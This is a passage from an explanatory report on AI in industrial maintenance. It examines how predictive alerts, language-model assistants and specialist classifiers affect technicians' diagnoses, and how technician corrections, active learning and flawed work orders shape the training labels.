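The "before" data run from September 2019 to March 2020, and the "after" data from March 2021 to November 2022. The study has no comparison group of depots without the software, so anything else that changed technicians' judgement between the two periods could be mistaken for the software's effect. For example, technicians who stayed gained a year's experience. The earlier period also covers only autumn and winter, when engines may fail in different ways than in spring and summer.

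The model accounts for higher repair costs but assumes that any unrecorded costs are unrelated to the engine's condition. If the pandemic made parts for minor repairs especially scarce, technicians would have skipped minor repairs and done the serious ones, and the model would wrongly attribute this pattern to better recognition of risk.

Another weak point is that Harris and Yellen assume the truck data contain everything technicians use to judge the risk of a breakdown. The data don't include a driver's report of a knocking noise or the smell of leaking coolant. If technicians relied on such clues before the software arrived and on the data afterwards, their estimated beliefs would improve even if their actual knowledge didn't. The score of 0.598 may therefore understate how well a technician working alone predicts breakdowns. It also comes from 4,406 truck-weeks, about a quarter as many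 as the later estimate, so the estimate of beliefs behind it is noisier and will usually predict breakdowns less well.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the model of beliefs. Repairs rose in the same week as the alert, and by much more than they previously had for the same patterns. Neither the pandemic nor a general gain in experience easily explains this.

The repair totals are also a rough check on the claim about avoided repairs. High-severity alerts appeared in about 2.6% of truck-weeks. At 18 extra repairs per 100 alerts, they should have raised the overall repair rate by about half a percentage point. The rate fell slightly instead, which suggests technicians did fewer repairs in weeks without an alert. But the margin of error is about one percentage point in either direction, and higher prices alone could have caused the fall. There is good evidence that the alerts changed which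 trucks technicians repaired, but the dollar savings are much less certain.

The estimate also changed between drafts. Yellen's June 2023 thesis, *Essays in Industrial Organization and Labor Economics*, used a neural network to estimate beliefs and found that the software closed 79% of the gap between actual and best possible costs. By October, the abstract in Harris (2023) gave savings of $343–686 per truck per year, and the January 2024 draft reduced them to $240–480. In both the thesis and the January draft, all of the gain came from lower repair costs.

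Harris (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in July 2025, along with unfinished work on which technicians benefit most. Those results would be useful because a fleet average could hide a difference like the one Allen and Choudhury found among IT staff, where the aid helped people with moderate experience but worsened beginners' performance.

### Language-model assistants on the shop floor

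The truck alerts name a component at risk, but a technician can't ask them what to do next. Language-model assistants are meant to answer such questions. *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how* (Lim, 2026) describes one that Rockwell, which makes industrial control equipment, uses at its own factory in Singapore. It was trained on the staff's expert knowledge, data from the company's manufacturing software and the machines' manuals. One employee, an engineering assistant, used to leaf through hundreds of pages to find an error code and its recommended fix. The company says workers now solve such problems faster.

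This is a company claim on Microsoft's news site, and Microsoft sells AI to manufacturers. It is plausible for error codes, because searching a long manual is slow and a technician can quickly check the answer against the original page. Finding the cause when the recommended fix doesn't work would be a much bigger achievement.

The factory's overall results can't settle the matter. The World Economic Forum recognised the site in June 2026 for measurable improvements in productivity, quality and support for its workforce, according to *Rockwell Automation Singapore Site Named a World Economic Forum Global Lighthouse* (2026), a company press release carried by Singapore Star. But IndustryWeek's *Rockwell’s Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI* (2026) describes many kinds of AI at the plant, from long-established machine learning to new AI agents. Any of them, or changes unrelated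 to AI, could have contributed to the improvements.

A plant could test such an assistant by making it available for a randomly chosen subset of stoppages. The plant would need to record how long each stoppage lasted and whether the same fault came back within, say, a week. Without the second measure, a repair that cleared an error code but left a worn part in place would count as a success for the assistant.

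### A language model above a specialist model

Many plants already have a specialist model, such as a classifier trained only to recognise bearing faults from vibration. An assistant can combine that model's diagnosis with other evidence and give the technician a single answer. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested whether this answer is better than the specialist model's diagnosis. No technicians took part, so the results concern only the software.

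The main test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard computer simulation of a chemical plant. Kim gave seven language models a numerical summary of each of 150 runs, divided equally among normal operation and five faults. Each model first made a diagnosis from the summary alone. It then received the same request again, to measure how often its answer changed without new information. Finally, it received the summary together with the specialist's diagnosis.

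| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
| Language models given the specialist's diagnosis | 77.4% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Whichever of the two was right alone | 92.8% |

The combination scored almost 13 points higher than the language models alone, but a plant that already had the specialist would have lost about six points by putting a language model on top of it (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12.0). The specialist and the language models often made different mistakes, so a perfect judge of which one to believe would have been right on nearly 93% of cases (last row).

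Most of the loss came from not following correct advice. Across the seven models, the specialist was right and the language model on its own was wrong in 295 cases, and the language model's final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. In another 99 cases, only the language model was right at first, and it changed its correct answer in just 15. Clinicians showed the same imbalance in most of the medical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed.

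The average hides very different habits:

| Language model | Accepted the specialist's correction | Kept its own right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

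Researchers also use these two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, to study people. Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always deferred to the specialist. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, but it was as accurate as the specialist on its own, so ignoring the specialist did not reduce its overall accuracy. No model did well on both measures. Changing the language model behind a plant's assistant could therefore change how the assistant treats every specialist diagnosis, even if the screen looks the same.

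### Attempts to make the combination work

Kim tried several remedies. In one, Kim told the models that both sources could be wrong and to choose the diagnosis better supported by the evidence. The models then accepted wrong advice in six cases instead of 15, but missed 161 corrections instead of 140, and accuracy was 76.1%.

The models did worse when reminded of their own earlier diagnosis. They missed 215 of the 295 corrections, and accuracy fell to 72.2%. This looks like the way people stick to an answer they committed to before seeing advice. But the reminder always came just before the final instruction, so its position in the request may have mattered more than its content.

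The shortfall was similar with a different specialist. Letting four of the models reason for longer made their unaided diagnoses 5.2 points more accurate but improved the combined answer by only 2.2 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

In a separate test on bearing data, Kim found that more specific evidence made models on average about 25 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis when given wrong advice. Some requests contained only a general description of the vibration. Others also listed the frequencies at which a damaged inner or outer ring should show up, and how strong the vibration was there. The comparison used cases that a model had diagnosed correctly with both kinds of request. A plant that sends its assistant only a general summary of the vibration may be making it unnecessarily easy to mislead.

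The shortfall may be smaller in some plants. Kim's request described the specialist's diagnosis as a starting assumption and not physical evidence, which may have encouraged the models to discount it. Kim also chose a specialist that made mistakes and disagreed with the language models often enough to make the comparison informative. A more accurate specialist would leave less to gain from combining it with the language models.

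The other direct comparisons were less clear. On two sets of bearing data, Kim compared the human-AI combination 22 times with whichever of the two did better alone. In 18 comparisons the difference could have been chance, in three the combination was reliably worse, and in one it was reliably better. A plant has little reason to assume that its own assistant will improve a specialist's diagnosis, though the evidence doesn't show that every assistant makes it worse.

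### A technician who sees only the assistant's answer

Suppose the vibration classifier correctly identifies a bearing fault, but the assistant processes its output and displays a diagnosis of misaligned shafts. If the screen shows only the assistant's answer, the technician doesn't know there was a different diagnosis to consider. She may check the alignment carefully, find it slightly off and correct it, while the bearing goes on failing.

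The assistant's answer also misleads the technician about how much evidence there is. In Kim's test, combining sensor data, a specialist model and the manuals produced less accurate diagnoses than using one of them alone, though she might reasonably expect the combination to have the strengths of all three.

Showing the technician both diagnoses would give her a useful warning when they disagree. Kim's counts imply that the language models' final answers were wrong in 237 of 1,050 cases, and that the specialist had given a different diagnosis in at least 150 of these. A technician who investigated every disagreement would have to check between 23% and 30% of cases. If her checks always found the true cause, about 92% or more of the final diagnoses would be right. Real checks will miss some faults, but on these figures checking is most likely to help when the diagnoses disagree.

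When a technician can't check a diagnosis, she should probably follow the specialist model over the assistant if the specialist has a better record on that kind of fault. When the two disagreed and one of them was right, it was the specialist 149 times and the assistant 87 times. This applies only to faults the specialist has learned to recognise. A bearing classifier can't diagnose a blocked pipe, but an assistant that has read the operator's notes might.

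If the assistant agrees with the specialist, it may just be repeating the specialist's diagnosis, as Claude Sonnet 5 usually did. As with a technician and a model, their agreement means more if the assistant answers first, though a faulty sensor feeding both could still mislead them.

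## Technicians' corrections as training data for the model

When a technician rejects a diagnosis, the plant can use her correction to retrain the model so that it makes the same mistake less often. Suppose the software diagnoses gear wear in a conveyor gearbox, but the real problem is a loose mounting. Her correction goes through five steps:

1. She finds the loose mounting, tightens it and sees the vibration fall.
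2. On the work order she rejects "gear wear", picks the code for a loose mounting and adds a short note.
3. An engineer or a program cleans the record, matching the work order to the right gearbox and to the vibration recorded before the repair.
4. The recording and its corrected cause become a training example. Retraining adjusts the model so that "loose mounting" gets a higher score for recordings like this one.
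5. The next time a gearbox vibrates this way, the software may list a loose mounting first.

One correction may change the model very little if hundreds of older examples contradict it. A careless correction can do harm, though. For example, if the engineer in step 3 attaches the vibration recorded after the repair, the model learns to diagnose a loose mounting in gearboxes that run smoothly.

Some software can use a correction without retraining. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, tested this on photographs of manufactured products. Their detector stores examples of what normal products look like and flags any image that differs too much from them. When a quality engineer marks a flagged product as normal, the software adds the unfamiliar parts of that image to the store, and the change takes effect at once.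 When the detector started with ten good samples, corrections closed a median of 66% of the performance gap between it and a detector built from the full training set. They reliably improved detection in 12 of the 15 categories tested and worsened it in none. All of the gain came from correcting false alarms, while correcting missed defects made almost no difference.

The researchers used a simulated engineer who always answered correctly, so the results don't show how much damage a real engineer's mistakes would do. They also found that testing the detector on the images it had learned from raised its score towards perfect. A plant therefore has to judge an updated model on cases kept out of the training data.

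### Choosing which cases to ask about

*Technical Language Supervision for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis in Process Industry* (2021) notes that diagnosing faults from monitoring data typically takes analysts with years of training, and that realistic data sets with accurate labels are hard to develop. Labelled data from one plant are also unlikely to transfer well to another, because process plants differ so much.

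Active learning is a way to get more out of each label. The software picks the cases whose answers should teach the model most, an expert labels them, and the plant retrains the model before the next round of questions. The usual approach is to ask about the cases where the model is least certain, often measured by entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to each possible fault, and the sum runs over all of them. If the model gives gear wear and a loose mounting 50% each for one gearbox, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives them 95% and 5% for another, the entropy is 0.20. The software would ask the technician about the first gearbox.

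Jun, Zaman and Chan (2023), in *Applications of Active Learning in Predictive Maintenance*, tried this on data from an aircraft engine's lubrication system. The data came from 13 sensors and covered normal running and five faults. They started with 30 labelled cases and let the model choose the rest. The table gives the accuracy of XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees.

| Labelled cases in total | Chosen at random | Partly chosen by the model |
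|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.8% | 84.4% |
| 60 | 85.5% | 94.3% |
| 90 | 89.6% | 97.0% |

A model that chose half of its 60 labeled cases did better than one trained on 90 randomly selected cases. But the researchers tested on only 30 cases, so the 8.8-point lead over random selection at 60 labels amounts to fewer than three cases. A single decision tree did worse with this method, scoring 62.3%, compared with 84.4% when its 60 cases were selected at random. Jun and colleagues think that some models learn too much from the unusual cases and too little from the ordinary ones.

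Uncertain cases can also be nearly identical, and labelling all of them wastes the expert's time. Li, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Anomaly detection in rotating machinery via active learning of unlabeled vibration samples*, grouped the most uncertain recordings and requested a label for one from each group. They came close to the accuracy of a fully labelled data set with about 33% of the labels on a bearing test rig and about 15% on a centrifugal-compressor rig. Trajkova, Rožanec and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection of Manufactured Products*, reduced labelling on inspection data from Philips without making the models less accurate.

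Active learning doesn't always help, though. In the experiment with product photographs, choosing the uncertain cases worked no better than choosing at random.

In Li and colleagues' test, the "expert" was the data set's own answer key. In practice, someone may have to open the machine to find the answer. If each answer took a two-hour inspection, the 30 questions in the lubrication example would take 60 hours, and technicians would still get some wrong. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem of wrong answers at Ford, where technicians sort warranty claims into categories and their labels update a classifier. The claims that the classifier is least sure about also tend to be the hardest for people, so active learning collects labels where they are least reliable.

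If the plant asks technicians to check only the diagnoses with low model confidence, it will miss the model's confident mistakes. For example, if the model assigns a 98% probability to gear wear every time a mounting is loose, technicians will never be asked about those gearboxes. *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection* (2022) warns of the same problem in factory inspection, where a defective part that the model has passed as good may never be labelled. A daily review list can also miss such mistakes. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the French electricity company EDF that sends experts only the most abnormal production forecasts, which limits the number of alerts but leaves the other forecasts unreviewed. Adding a few randomly chosen cases to the expert's list would give the plant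 some chance of finding confident mistakes.

### Records with no cause in them

Most plants already have years of work orders that could supply labels, but their quality is often poor. *Plant Memory* (2026) describes a month of maintenance records from a rice-processing plant. The records listed the material used, its quantity and its cost, but mostly left out the symptom, the root cause and the action taken. Staff wrote "brg" for bearing and "Plmbr Blck" for plummer block. They tagged some bearing and belt replacements as preventive and comparable work as corrective, so counting only corrective orders as failures would miss some failures.

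Engineers labelling records like these have little to go on except the part. Suppose misaligned shafts destroy a pump bearing, and the technician replaces the bearing and logs "bearing". The model then learns to classify the pattern as a bearing fault, and the next technician who follows its advice fits another bearing that will fail in the same way. In the rice plant, one elevator had a bearing change, a sprocket change and "general maintenance" within a month, recorded on three unlinked orders. They may have had a common cause, but a model trained on the records would treat them as three separate jobs.

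*Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) found similar problems in 16,316 maintenance records, including missing codes, generic entries and maintenance types that contradicted the written description. It points out that a work order documents what someone did. Establishing that a part failed, and why, requires other evidence, such as sensor data and alarm logs.

A technician's note can be accurate and still mislabel training data. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example of a sensor or cable that malfunctions occasionally while a bearing fault slowly develops on the same machine. If the note mentions only the cable, automatically labeling the past month of recordings with it will train the model to classify early bearing damage as a cable fault.

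Language models can do some of the cleaning. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) used one, together with an international standard, to draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes for chillers and apply them to uncoded work orders. A model can turn "brg chgd" into a standard code, but it can't recover a cause that nobody wrote down, and if it guesses one, the record will look more complete than it is. A work order with separate boxes for the symptom, the part replaced and the cause, and with "unknown" as an accepted answer, would prevent some of these problems when the record is first written.

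### When the suggestion becomes the label

Good codes don't help if technicians simply confirm what the software suggested. Suppose the software makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 850 are right, and technicians correct 60 of the 150 wrong ones. They confirm everything else, including the other 90 wrong suggestions.

| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Technician confirmed | 850 | 90 |
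| Technician corrected | 0 | 60 |

The plant's records contain 940 confirmed suggestions, so the model appears to be 94% accurate when the truth is 85%. If *a* is the true accuracy and *c* is the share of wrong suggestions that technicians correct, then, as long as they never change a right one,

recorded accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

Now suppose technicians grow careless and correct only 30 of the 150. The recorded accuracy rises to 97%, and a manager could easily read this as progress, although the model hasn't changed.

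Retraining on these records may still help. If all 60 corrections name the right cause, 910 of the 1,000 labels are right, compared with the model's 850. But the other 90 labels repeat the model's mistakes, and retraining will reinforce them. These errors are all among the confirmed cases, so reviewing the 60 corrections won't reveal them.

Recorded accuracy can also match true accuracy by accident. In the earlier example of 400 suggestions and 40 overrides, the model was right 360 times and technicians accepted 360 suggestions, so true and recorded accuracy are both 90%. Yet 52 of the resulting labels were wrong. Technicians accepted 24 wrong suggestions, replaced 24 right ones with wrong diagnoses, and replaced four wrong ones with other wrong diagnoses.

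*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how far a language model's suggestions can shift people's labels. In this experiment, which was outside industry, 410 online workers tagged quotations from community conversations with themes from a fixed list. Some worked alone, while others saw tags suggested by GPT-4 and could accept or ignore them. The researchers compared GPT-4's tags with the majority view of five people, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missed tags. The same GPT-4 tags scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen the suggestions as text.

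The suggestions also changed how common a theme appeared to be. People working without suggestions found one theme, about basing decisions on data, in 4 of the 200 quotations, while people with suggestions found it in 19. If a plant installs a model that favours a particular fault code, its records could show a similar false rise in that code. The effect is probably smaller for machine faults, because a technician can often measure whether a shaft is out of line, whereas the themes were a matter of interpretation and the people identifying them weren't experts.

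Some evidence, however, suggests that a model's hints don't pull people towards the same answers. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech, people who had been labelling posts with a model's hints then labelled 500 new ones without them. Agreement between the labellers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them. If the hints had been pulling them together, agreement should have been noticeably higher with hints. But the check compared the labellers only with each other, so it can't show whether either set of labels was right.

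### When a correction takes more work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the original paper on the annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, supports the finding mentioned earlier that extra work discourages corrections, but adds a complication. The researchers showed online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse-gas emissions. Above each table was a value supposedly extracted by an AI but actually chosen by the researchers, and the workers had to decide whether it was correct. Half the workers, chosen at random, also had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as wrong.

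Workers who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values, but they also rejected fewer right values, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for who the workers were and how long they took. The scores cover the last seven tables, four of which had wrong values.

Accepting a wrong diagnosis may harm the training data more than rejecting a right one, because the technician's label then always matches the model's mistake. A technician who rejects a right diagnosis might enter any of several other causes, and such errors partly cancel out over many cases. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who reviewed suggested labels made more systematic errors than people who labelled from scratch. The extra typing could therefore make the data worse for retraining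 even though accuracy stayed the same, but the researchers did not train a model to test this.

Workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and 77% of values taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for reporting emissions. If technicians are similar, the model will learn from their corrections to avoid simple mix-ups, such as confusing pump 3 with pump 4, long before it learns anything about subtle faults.

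Workers who had been sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than enthusiasts, so a plant that asks only the project's keenest supporters to review the AI's suggestions may collect too many confirmations. Neither a bonus for the most accurate workers nor a run of three wrong suggestions at the start made a clear difference.

Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how well people would have done without them. The participants were also paid online workers with no particular knowledge of emissions. Still, the design resembles many work-order screens, where one click accepts a diagnosis but rejecting it means searching a long list of codes. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether suggestions are right and another supply the corrections. In a plant, the technician could mark a diagnosis as wrong with one click and leave a reliability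 engineer to fill in the cause after the repair. This takes up the engineer's time, and some details will be lost by then.

*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that counts every flagged anomaly as a false alarm in retraining unless an expert explicitly confirms it. This prevents unreviewed alerts from being treated as correct, but if busy technicians confirm only half of the real faults, the model is trained to treat the other half as false alarms. Excluding unreviewed cases from the training data avoids both errors but leaves fewer labels.

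### Repairs that hide the outcome

Models that predict failures pose a further difficulty, because a repair prompted by a correct warning prevents the failure that would have confirmed it. Suppose 100 bearings show the same early vibration, and 60 of them would fail within a month if nobody acted. Technicians replace 90 straight away, and six of the remaining ten fail.

The records now contain 100 bearings with this vibration and six failures. A model trained on these records would put the risk at 6% instead of 60%, and the plant might turn the alert off, which would bring the failures back. Using only the ten bearings that stayed in service gives the correct 60% in this example, but probably wouldn't in practice, since technicians tend to leave the healthiest-looking bearings in place.

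Counting every replacement as a failure doesn't solve the problem either. It would put the risk at 96% and credit the model with a correct prediction every time someone removed a sound bearing because of its alert. The truck fleet described earlier had the same problem on a smaller scale. Technicians repaired the engine in the same week as more than a third of the high-severity alerts, so nobody could tell which of those trucks would have broken down.

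### Four remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a diagnosis before the suggestion appears | Suggestions that shape labels | Technicians' time |
| Inspecting removed parts | Hidden outcomes, and parts logged as causes | Workshop time |
| Blind review of a random sample | Inflated accuracy figures | Experts' time |
| Leaving some cases without suggestions | Suggestions that shape labels | Less help with those cases |

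When technicians record a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer, the plant gets a label that isn't anchored on that answer. The best evidence that this matters is the gap between 0.47 and 0.79 in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. Recording a diagnosis first takes little effort when the evidence is already on a screen, but much more when the technician has to take measurements. The first diagnosis is still only an independent opinion, so the plant should keep it alongside the repair findings and not train on it alone.

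Inspecting removed parts comes closest to showing their true condition. Li and colleagues note that reliable labels often require inspection or disassembly, which is expensive and can conflict with production. Parts that have already been replaced are easier to inspect, because the machine is running again. If cutting open and examining a bearing takes 20 minutes, all 90 in the example would take 30 hours. The plant would learn how many were damaged, and the damage might also point to a cause, such as poor lubrication. It still wouldn't learn how long each bearing would have lasted, since one with a small crack might run for months. None of these studies compared models trained with and without such inspections, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

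In a blind review, a second expert diagnoses a case from the sensor data and the repair findings without seeing the model's suggestion or the technician's answer. Hiding both matters because, as *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) points out, reviewers can also anchor on an answer they are shown, and they find the work so tedious that they avoid effort. The plant must also pick the cases at random, since reviewing only disputed ones would miss the 90 wrong diagnoses that technicians confirmed.

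A fairly small sample is enough to show that the 94% is inflated. If an expert reviews 100 of the 940 confirmed suggestions and makes no mistakes, she should find about ten errors. Allowing for chance, the plant could then estimate the model's true accuracy at roughly 80% to 90%. At 20 minutes a case, the review would take about 33 hours. The hate-speech study shows that such a check is practical, although it compared agreement, not accuracy. A blind review can measure a problem well but do little to fix it, because 100 corrected labels won't outweigh the 80 or so wrong ones that remain.

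Withholding suggestions in some cases provides labels that the model hasn't influenced and a fair comparison between diagnoses made with and without it. The group that worked alone served this purpose in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. However, technicians lose the model's help in those cases. If they diagnose 70% of faults correctly alone and 83% with the model, withholding suggestions from 50 cases would lead to six or seven extra wrong diagnoses. The plant could limit this by showing the suggestion after the technician has committed to a diagnosis, which would make this approach the same as the first remedy.

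None of this shows what would have happened without a repair. To find out, the plant has to leave some flagged parts in service, and it should choose them at random. If six out of ten such bearings failed, the true risk could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, which is a wide range but would be enough to show that the 6% in the records was far too low. Six breakdowns may be acceptable for cheap fans with a standby, but not for equipment whose failure could hurt someone.

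### When the expert is wrong

All of these remedies depend on people's diagnoses, which are often wrong. In the example with 40 overrides, the model had been right on 24, so retraining on those overrides would have taught it more errors than corrections. Technicians' feedback is still worth using, because the alternative labels come from the model itself or from old work orders, which have the problems described above. A sensible response is to give more weight to labels based on a measurement or an inspection of the opened machine than to labels based on opinion.

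Asking several technicians helps if they make different mistakes. If three technicians are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, their majority answer will be right on about 90% of yes-or-no questions. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will still be right only 80% of the time. *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for labels from people and AI, warns that systems which assume independent judgements can mistake a shared bias for strong evidence. This risk clearly applies when the technicians have all read the same AI suggestion.

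A simple majority vote also ignores that some people are more reliable than others. Ahadi and colleagues describe a classic method by Dawid and Skene that estimates the right labels and each person's reliability together. It can start from the majority answers, estimate from them how often each person errs on each kind of fault, and then recount the votes, giving more weight to the more reliable people. It repeats the last two steps until the answers stop changing. If one technician calls nearly every vibration misalignment, his misalignment labels will count for little. The method needs several people to label the same cases, which is expensive, and it can't detect an error that they all share.

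Ahadi and colleagues wanted to avoid paying for repeated labels, so their method collects only one per case. They assume that a wrong label is more likely when the technician is less accurate and when the model is less certain about the case. The method keeps the highest of these chances as low as possible by giving the cases the model is least certain about to the most accurate technicians, up to the number each can handle. On public data sets and a set of real warranty claims, the resulting classifiers were the most accurate or close to it in most tests. However, the plant has to know how accurate each technician is, and its best technicians will spend more of their time labelling.

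Labellers sometimes disagree because a case is unclear. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* recommends offering "in-between" labels so that people can mark difficult cases instead of forcing them into a category. It also recommends setting aside cases for further review when labellers disagree. In *JABER*, the choices are to accept a label, inspect again, get a new label, send the case to arbitration or leave it unresolved. If two engineers disagree about whether a gearbox has worn teeth or a loose mounting, a technician can tighten the bolts and measure the vibration again. If that doesn't settle it, the plant can leave the case out of the training data until someone opens the gearbox.
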